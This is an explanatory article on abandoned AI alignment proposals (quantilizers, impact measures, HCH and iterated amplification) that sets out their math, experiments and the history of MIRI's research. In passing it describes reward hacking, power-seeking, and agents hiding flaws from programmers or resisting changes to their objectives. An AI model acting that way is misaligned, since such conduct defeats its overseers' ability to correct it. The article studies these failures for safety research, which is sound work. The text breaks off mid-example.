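# Abandoned AI alignment proposals: quantilizers, impact measures, HCH and iterated amplification

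## What these proposals were meant to prevent

Quantilizers, impact measures, HCH and iterated amplification are general designs, proposed between about 2012 and 2018, for keeping a very capable AI system safe. They belong to AI alignment, which *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. By 2022 most of the researchers who proposed them had moved on to other work, though parts of each design survive in how companies now train language models, and some researchers have taken up individual ideas again.

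These proposals differ considerably in design, but all were meant to address the danger of an agent that compares everything it could do and takes whichever action scores highest against a fixed objective. Nobody knows how to write an objective that covers everything people care about, so a strong enough agent might score very well while damaging things the objective left out.

### An agent that maximises

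Decision theorists call the idealised form of this agent an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest expected utility. AI researchers commonly use such maximisers as a model of idealised agents, according to *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on these questions.

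Most software in 2015 did not look much like an expected utility maximiser, so the claim that advanced systems would come to resemble one needed an argument. Bales sets out a simple one in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Unless an agent decides by maximising expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and finish with the original drink and three pence less. An advanced system would presumably not be exploitable in this way, and so would behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached a similar conclusion by arguing that systems able to improve themselves would tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

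Machine learning has its own version of this picture, and most experiments on these designs use its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The agent might be a robot that cleans a living room, similar to the office-cleaning robot used as the running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). At each step, the robot receives a description of the state (where the furniture and dirt are, and how much battery remains) and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the state changes. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

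A Markov decision process is the same set-up in mathematical form: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) that the agent will land in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, adds one condition, the Markov property: these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, often with later rewards given less weight. The textbook defines the Q-value of an action as the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

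Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for a clean room and subtracts 1 point for each minute of work. The reward has no term for vases. The route around a vase takes four minutes, so its Q-value is 6. The straight route knocks the vase over but takes three minutes, so its Q-value is 7, and the robot chooses it. Even if the straight route had a one in ten chance of jamming the robot and earning no points, its Q-value would be 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, and the robot would still choose it.

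The textbook builds on the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. It warns that the rewards must then indicate what the designer truly wants. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture pieces and lose the game.

### Why a slightly wrong objective looked dangerous

The piece count in chess is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that a designer gives a system in place of what the designer actually wants. Proxies are hard to avoid because the real objective takes too much work to measure. For a cleaning robot, Amodei and colleagues suggest, the real objective might be how happy the owner would be after a few hours of closely inspecting the result. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training run, so the designer uses something easier to measure, such as whether any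 dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on visible dirt can score well by cleaning, but also by covering the mess with something its camera cannot see through or by switching the camera off.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Its designer might notice that the robot cleans better when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

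Such failures had already occurred in practice. Ji and colleagues cite an agent that learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and collected bonus items instead of racing. Amodei and colleagues describe an older case in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Neither failure did any harm. Engineers can usually find and correct such failures in testing, as Amodei and colleagues concede for the relatively simple systems of their day.

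What made researchers expect worse was the link between the strength of the optimiser and the size of the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* expects to appear roughly in this order as optimisation gets stronger:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so the option with the top score is partly just the luckiest one.
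- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, as with bleach and cleanliness, so pushing up the proxy achieves nothing.
- Extremal: the highest scores lie in conditions so unusual that the correlation people observed in ordinary life no longer holds.
- Adversarial: another agent, or some product of the system's own search, exploits the proxy for a different end.

If that order is right, tests on weak systems will miss the most serious failures. An adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and one that arises from the system's own optimisation will not exist until that optimisation is powerful enough to create it.

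Optimisation can also produce extreme results for a more mechanical reason. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that when a system optimises a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If a hundred quantities describe the living room and the reward uses three, nothing in the reward stops the system from changing any of the other ninety-seven to raise its score slightly. Amodei and colleagues argue that such changes will more often hurt than help, because the room already reflects what its owners like.

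In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to place minor harms, such as a broken vase, and catastrophes on one scale. The top of the scale is the value people would have enjoyed had nobody deployed the agent. A much lower point is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in some arbitrary arrangement. A broken vase reduces value slightly from the top. A catastrophe reduces it by a large part of the distance between the two points, and so undoes much of what past human effort has achieved. On their account, an agent can cause a catastrophe without malice, just as people who cut down a rainforest are not trying to hurt the animals.

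The argument linking vases to catastrophes is called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach if an agent has more resources and continues to exist. Omohundro listed the sub-goals that should follow, which Taylor and colleagues summarise as keeping others from changing the agent's objective, avoiding destruction, using resources more efficiently, acquiring more of them, and improving its own thinking. Giving the agent a modest goal may not prevent this behaviour. In their example, a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips might still use everything within reach to make sure that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors were not at fault.

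The same reasoning undermines the usual remedy of finding the bug and fixing it. Repairing a flawed objective makes the current one less likely to be achieved, so a system that understands its situation has an incentive to hide the flaw from its programmers.

Researchers still dispute how much of this holds up. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) tried to formalize the intuition by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In its Atari example, staying alive helps both an agent that aims to finish the game and one that only seeks novelty. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much, since one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad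 (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more critical and argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the case for existential risk. These objections concern the catastrophic failures. The vase and bleach failures require only a reward that leaves something out, so they can occur even if the agent doesn't seek power.

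### Three responses

One response was to make the agent optimise less hard. Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of actions, such as those a human might take, so it seldom chooses the unusual action that happens to score highest.

Other researchers did not change the optimiser but penalised side effects. An impact measure lowers the agent's score according to how much it changes the world, or changes what can still be achieved in it. This gives a robot a reason to walk around a vase instead of knocking it over, even if its designer never thought of vases.

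The remaining response was to build an overseer able to judge the work. HCH and iterated amplification were meant to do this by combining many small human judgements, so that the training signal would come from something closer to the owner's careful inspection than to a dirt detector.

Researchers at MIRI called work on stating the right objective "value specification" and work on systems that stay safe under a wrong objective "error tolerance". Quantilizers and impact measures are attempts at error tolerance. The overseer designs lean toward value specification, because a judge who can assess the system's work well reduces the error in the objective.

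Taylor and colleagues also set a demanding standard, which explains much of how researchers later judged these designs. A solution had to keep working for systems far more capable than any that existed. They did not consider a method satisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligence and asked for problems that people could study on the machine-learning systems of the day. Impact measures and oversight appear in both papers, so judgments of the same idea could differ sharply depending on which standard was applied.

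### Absorbed, dropped, revived

"Abandoned" here covers proposals that have been absorbed, dropped or revived. A proposal has been absorbed if its mechanism is still used inside another method, often under another name. It has been dropped if nobody works on it, and revived if researchers have taken it up again under its own name. Different parts of the same design can have different fates.

"Abandoned" may not be the right word for some of these proposals. The January 2024 version of the survey by Ji and colleagues gives iterated amplification its own heading, alongside debate and other techniques, in its discussion of scalable oversight. These are methods that let weaker judges supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. The heading suggests that the idea has not been abandoned, though it does not show that anyone is building it.

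Researchers disagree about milder optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, cites Taylor's work but rejects the approach because limiting an agent's planning in general would sacrifice too much performance. The same part of the plan is more favourable to another kind of limit, training the agent only on short-term outcomes together with an overseer's approval. Other researchers have continued the earlier line of work. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) cites Taylor's paper, and *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* presents its project, which uses no utility function, as a complement to quantilizers.

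Two other designs from the same years address the same worry. Shutdown indifference is meant to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. Assistance games leave the agent uncertain about its objective, so it has to learn the objective from a person.

| Design | Authors | Dates | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-impact AI | Stuart Armstrong, later with Benjamin Levinstein | 2012–2017 | Penalise side effects |
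| HCH and iterated amplification | Paul Christiano and colleagues | 2014–2018 | Build a capable overseer |
| Quantilizers | Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Optimise less hard |
| Shutdown indifference | Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2015 | Remove the incentive to resist shutdown |
| Assistance games | Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2016 | Keep the agent uncertain about its objective |
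| Relative reachability | Victoria Krakovna and colleagues | 2018 | Penalise side effects |
| Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | Alexander Turner and colleagues | 2018–2020 | Penalise side effects |

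## Quantilizers, 2015 to 2019

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a way of getting useful work out of a system whose objective is slightly wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier suggested building AI systems that satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of maximising, but Taylor and colleagues explain why this may not help. Suppose someone asks a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paperclips and will accept any plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The first plan the system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. A satisficer would accept that plan because it meets the minimum standard and nothing steers the system towards more ordinary plans.

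Taylor's answer was to have the quantilizer draw its actions from a base distribution that the designer assumes to be mostly safe. This distribution might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it in the same situation. In MIRI's example, a system that has to reduce cancer rates could do so by making another fatal disease more common. Hardly anyone would try that, so the quantilizer seldom does either, even if its utility function gives the plan a high score.

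### The rule and its guarantee

A q-quantilizer, where 0 < q ≤ 1, sorts actions from highest to lowest expected utility and adds up their probabilities under the base distribution, in that order, until the total reaches q. If γ(a) is the base probability of action a, each action in this top part gets the new probability γ(a)/q, and each action below it gets zero. Dividing by q makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets only the probability needed to bring the new total to 1.

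A quantilizer needs an extra rule for actions that tie at the cut-off score. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey follows Taylor and orders them arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

When q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it ends up taking the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

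The safety guarantee follows from the definition in two steps. First, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Second, let c(a) be some harm from action a that the utility function misses, with c(a) never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

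The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times the expected harm from the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. The proof requires the harm to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

Taylor also showed that no other rule does better under the same guarantee. An adversary who sees the agent's strategy could choose which actions are harmful, subject only to a limit on the average harm under the base distribution. If the agent makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the adversary can assign all the harm to that action and break the bound. So any strategy that keeps the bound must cap each action at 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer scores highest under those caps because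 it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The same reasoning counts against some obvious alternatives, such as adding a score for imitating people to the proxy score and letting the agent maximise the sum. As Carey points out, such an agent still chooses a single action. If the actions form a continuum, that action has a base probability of zero, and nothing limits the hidden harm it could do.

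### A worked example

Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely actions, with scores from 1 to 1,000. The action that scores 1,000 is a catastrophe that does 1,000 points of harm, but the utility function omits this harm. The other actions do no hidden harm.

| Agent | Actions it may take | Chance of catastrophe | Average score | Average score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
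| Maximiser | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 995.5 | 895.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 950.5 | 940.5 |
| Base distribution, q = 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 500.5 | 499.5 |

The maximiser is certain to cause the catastrophe. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses among ten actions and causes it one time in ten. That is 100 times the base rate of one in 1,000, the most the guarantee allows. Raising q to 0.1 lowers the score by 45 points but reduces the chance of catastrophe to one in 100. The best q in this example is about 0.045, but a designer would need to know the hidden cost to work that out.

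The designer sees only the scores, which keep rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky for this reason, comparing q to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Testing may not help much, because at q = 0.1 there is about an 82 per cent chance that twenty trial runs will pass without the catastrophe.

### Difficulties and replies

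The guarantee is relative, so it can't make an unsafe base distribution safe. If only the ten top-ranked of the 1,000 actions were catastrophic, the base distribution would cause a catastrophe one time in a hundred and the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one every time. The bound would still hold, since 100 times one in a hundred is 1. The method offers much protection only if catastrophes are considerably rarer than q under the base distribution. One reply is to use quantilizers only for tasks in which people rarely do anything disastrous. Taylor also proposed a "targeted-impact" version, which requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within some restricted domain.

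The bound does not limit common small harms. If four in ten human cleaners scuff the floor, a cap of 100 times that rate exceeds 100%, so a quantilizer may scuff the floor every time if doing so saves a minute. Carey argues in a companion essay, *When to use quantilization*, that a teacher might forget to penalise some rare failure but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. Designers can see common harms in the demonstrations and write them into the utility function. This seems reasonable for scuffed floors, but less so for harms that people routinely cause without noticing.

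Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee much faster. Suppose the agent makes ten choices in a row, each with ten equally likely options, and a catastrophe happens only if it picks one particular option every time. Under the base distribution, the chance of this is one in 10¹⁰. If the agent instead quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1, it always takes the top option. The catastrophe is then certain if the dangerous option has the highest score at every step, because each of the ten steps multiplies the chance by 10.

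The agent can avoid this by treating a whole plan as a single action. It ranks all 10¹⁰ plans and picks at random from the best tenth, so no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely and the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a billion. But this requires a base distribution over entire plans and a way to rank them. Each plan must also specify what to do if something unexpected happens, which makes the number of plans very large.

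Even for a single decision, there may be no satisfactory value of q. A higher q gives a tighter bound on hidden harm but makes the agent more like the people it imitates. That may be fine for cleaning a room, where one human attempt in ten is probably quite good. But if only one attempt in a billion would find a cure for a disease, q has to be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to find it reliably, and the bound then rises to a billion times the base rate. Taylor and colleagues named this as the main problem with quantilizers in 2016. They wanted a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 per cent would probably solve the task, but they thought it difficult to define one.

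Researchers also disagree about what a quantilizer might build. A satisficer could hand its work to a maximiser, since a maximiser would be very likely to achieve a good enough result. MIRI replied that a quantilizer would rarely do this, because people seldom delegate to a maximiser and the base distribution would reflect that. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or designs a successor. MIRI's reply limits the probability of any one act of delegation, but only if such acts remain rare in the base distribution, even when the agent's ordinary work is designing software.

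### When quantilizing is the best choice

Carey asked when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than an agent that only imitates people or only maximises. He split true performance into the explicit reward U, which the agent receives, and an implicit reward I, which covers everything the designer left out. The human demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k, so people may do some hidden harm, but no more than k on average.

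The best strategy depends on how large the implicit reward can be in each direction. If hidden harm can be unlimited and there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer guarantees an average performance of at least E_Q[U] − k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If hidden benefits are possible but limited to c, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but it falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because selecting for a high explicit reward may lose some of the good that people do without being asked.

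If harm is limited instead, so that no action can lose more than c, quantilizing with a q between 0 and 1 is no longer best. Maximising guarantees the highest available explicit reward minus c, while imitation guarantees the average explicit reward of the demonstrations minus k. The designer should choose whichever guarantee is higher. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

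In the essay, Carey doubted that an agent with broad autonomy could meet the conditions for quantilizing. Its actions might have what Taylor called butterfly effects, distant consequences that could be enormously good or bad, in which case only imitation would be safe in theory. He thought the question was open for narrower tasks. Quantilizing would suit them only if doing somewhat better than a person was enough, and if some fairly common actions scored well above the average, since otherwise imitation would be just as good.

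He tested the method on three simulated tasks, in each of which the explicit reward was a poor proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the agent earned its reward for being far to the right. The demonstrations were 901 runs that the experimenter played by hand.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the agent earned its reward for leaning forward. There were 3,835 human runs.
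- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, although players can run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey counted time spent on this trick as a hidden loss and used 380 runs from an existing dataset.

To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by explicit reward, kept the best fraction q and trained a neural network to copy them. Each run counted as a single action, which avoids the problem of multiplying bounds. The maximising agents gamed all three tasks and did badly on true performance, and the quantilizers beat them every time. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

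These results don't match the theory very well. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden loss there could not fall below zero, yet the method did best in Hopper. Carey noted that his agents learned from a sample of human runs instead of the full base distribution, and that the networks copied the best runs only approximately. The experiments suggest that quantilizing can prevent crude gaming of a reward. They give much weaker evidence that it improves on copying people, the comparison that matters for usefulness.

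### Later theory

Other researchers worked on agents that make many decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied an agent whose observed reward may be wrong in some states. Their quantilising agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward, which may be an error. They left open how an agent could set this threshold as it learns.

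Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, found a more general way to handle sequences. MIRI listed her two write-ups in its April and May 2018 newsletters. Her agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, where the hidden harm is an unknown penalty attached to states. A reference policy replaces the base distribution. The agent looks for the policy that does best against the worst possible penalty, assuming the reference policy's average penalty stays within a set limit.

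Kosoy showed that this is the same as maximising expected reward minus a penalty, which is a fixed weight times the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the agent would visit a state to how often the reference policy would. If the reference policy never enters a state, visiting it makes the ratio infinite, so the agent stays out. A series of small departures also counts against the agent if it leads somewhere the reference policy seldom goes. When later rewards shrink by a constant factor at each step, the agent can act on its current state alone, and its policy can be computed in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the agent must know in advance how its environment works, and Kosoy left the case where it has to learn this for later.

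Jobst Heitzig's group also gave up the ranking. In its 2024 work on non-maximizing policies, the user specifies a range for the expected total of one or more measured quantities, and the agent finds a policy that keeps the expected total within that range. Often many policies qualify, so the agent can choose among them by separate safety criteria. This method doesn't need a distribution of human behaviour, but it loses the quantilizer's bound on harms that nobody has measured. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes the group's project, SatisfIA, alongside Kosoy's posts.

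### The end of MIRI's machine-learning agenda

Quantilizers were briefly part of a substantial research programme. In May 2016 Taylor announced that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, then half of MIRI's team, would work mainly on a new agenda for at least the next year. They wanted to know what would happen if techniques similar to the machine learning of the day led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Impact measures and mild optimisation were two of the agenda's eight problems. Taylor presented mild optimisation partly as a backup, because a system that didn't optimise too hard might still do less damage if an impact measure missed something important.

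The agenda produced less than MIRI had hoped. Nate Soares, its executive director, rated progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI published the ratings in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). MIRI classed most of the agenda's work under error tolerance and value specification. For error tolerance, Soares predicted a 3 and recorded a 1 in both 2015 and 2016. For value specification, he predicted a 3 for 2016 and recorded a 2. He expected only a 1 for each in 2017. Work on logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, from the older and more theoretical agenda, got a 5 in both 2015 and 2016.

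The scores are a rough measure, because MIRI was rating its own largest technical result in each area and did not score quantilizers separately. Taylor was still at MIRI when it published the scores, so her later departure does not explain why they were low. By then she was working with two colleagues on a different question, whether certain idealised methods of learning from data could produce misaligned subagents.

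MIRI had also come to expect AGI sooner and thought it more likely to resemble existing machine learning. The 2016 agenda was meant for this situation, but MIRI planned to spend 2017 on new and exploratory directions instead. Later that year, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) described further work on the older agent foundations agenda and new lines of research that would need software engineers.

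MIRI kept the new work private. In 2017 it gave two main reasons. Published results might speed up the development of AGI and leave less time for safety research, and researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to weigh that risk for every result. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* made this a general policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios (2018) that the step seemed useful, if only because other researchers would learn what came of it.

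Two years later, Soares reported that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He was referring to the undisclosed research, not to quantilizers or the older theoretical agenda. According to *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in this research to keep their main efforts on it. MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches. Because most of the results stayed internal, outsiders had little way to check what MIRI had tried or why it had not worked.

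## Impact measures, 2012 to 2020

Impact measures address what Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the "do nothing else" part of an instruction. Someone who tells a robot to clean the living room also expects it to leave the rest of the house as it was. Between 2012 and 2020, several researchers tried to specify that expectation in a single form that would work for any task.

### Reduced-impact AI

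Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, began posting ideas for "reduced impact AI" in 2012. *The mathematics of reduced impact* starts from the idea that if a very capable system sets out to fill the universe with paperclips, its goal is the most relevant fact anyone could learn about the future. Knowing that a low-impact system exists, by contrast, would tell an observer very little about the future.

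Armstrong's first attempts to make this concrete were fairly contrived. A year later, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* gave an admittedly unrealistic example in which nobody watched the system work and an explosion destroyed any paperclip it made. Another post, *Reduced impact AI*, dropped such containment and gave the system a more useful task, destroying a comet with a giant laser on the Moon.

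Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gathered these ideas into one framework. The system maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its utility for the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that extra success at the task could never pay for unlimited impact.

The penalty needs a baseline, which is a state or course of events to measure change against. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the attempt to switch the system on fails. The system must be able to assign that world some probability, so they imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They used X to denote the event that the signal gets through.

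Any action moves some atoms, so a count of physical differences would be useless. One of their alternatives asks "twenty billion questions". The designers list a huge number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of values in a possible world w, then

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

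The impact measure is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any set of answers about the measured quantities. None of the quantities has to matter in itself. The hope is that a system could not take over the world without disturbing some of them.

Because the formula uses probabilities, it does not account for accidents that the system could not foresee. In one example, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which tips a very close election. The system had no way to predict this large effect, so the breakfast hardly changes the probabilities and the penalty stays small.

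It was harder to get useful work out of such a system. A designer could start with a very large μ, at which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the next step down might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might even be no safe setting, because the news that an AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or later AI research.

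They therefore looked for deliberate loopholes. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, compute the horizontal and vertical coordinates for a laser. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob only about worlds in which Alice is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so each can give the right coordinate without expecting a large impact. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. When Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, announced the write-up, Vanessa Kosoy replied that the example helps less than it seems to. A system confined to mathematics could find the coordinates safely if it had an exact mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid. Otherwise, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and the "correct" coordinate might be one that exploits some unintended way of influencing the world.

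Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and nobody could have computed the penalty for a realistic world. They also listed unsolved problems. An agent able to rewrite itself might change the part that calculates R, and many low-impact systems could together have a large impact.

### Baselines and deviations

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind brought the idea into reinforcement learning, where they could test it, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). At every step they subtracted β · d(s; s′) from the agent's reward, where d measures how far the current state s deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their later revision of the paper treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices and shows that a bad choice of either causes its own kind of misbehaviour.

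The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. But in a restaurant with a conveyor belt, a dish of sushi travels towards a customer who will eat it. Eating it would irreversibly change the world from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

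The inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the present with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal.

But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. If the penalty is 2 points a step and 15 steps remain, the agent will lose 30 of its 50 points by leaving the vase safe. It does better to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

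The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. On the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so putting it back would not reduce the agent's penalty.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | Typical failure |
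|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the sushi away from the customer |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Misses some harm that arrives later |

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model predicts what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it skipped that action too. The penalty is based on the difference between the two predictions. Doing nothing can still be a poor standard. If the driver of a car does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes.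 An agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

To measure deviation from the baseline, earlier work on safe exploration had mostly used reachability, which is how easily the agent can get back to a given state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor. An unreachable state has a reachability of 0. If the penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline, every irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

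Relative reachability takes the average loss over all states instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. Imagine ten vases, each intact or broken, which gives 1,024 possible arrangements. With γ = 1, so that only the possibility of reaching a state counts, an agent that has broken nothing can still reach all of them. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach and costs 0.5. Breaking a second costs another 0.25, and breaking all ten costs 0.999 in total. The penalty grows with the damage, though in this example the last vase adds only about a thousandth of a point.

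The experiments used small grid worlds, with 10,000 training episodes and 20 repetitions for each combination. An agent trained with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline took the sushi and scored 0 on a scale where 1 was the best behaviour. With the inaction baseline and γ below 1, it put the vase back and again scored 0. In a third world, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner, where it would stay for good. The agent failed with simple unreachability under every baseline, because neither push allowed an exact return to the start. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side.

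The stepwise baseline did best overall when combined with relative reachability or with Turner's measure. Relative reachability with γ = 1 also worked with the plain inaction baseline, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. These scores are probably too high, since the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score could train the agent on it instead of using a penalty.

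Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, although people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from human feedback. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Krakovna doubted that any measure could be useful without information about human values.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, then at Oregon State University, replaced states with goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, set out and published at a conference in 2020, penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Each auxiliary goal is a reward function R_i, and its Q-value, Q_i(s, a), is the most reward of that kind the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, then

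Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale makes the result independent of the auxiliary rewards' units.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 1.0 or a detour that earns 0.9. Two auxiliary goals would each be worth 10 if the robot did nothing. The shortcut breaks something that one of these goals depends on, which cuts that goal's value to 4. The detour leaves both at 10.

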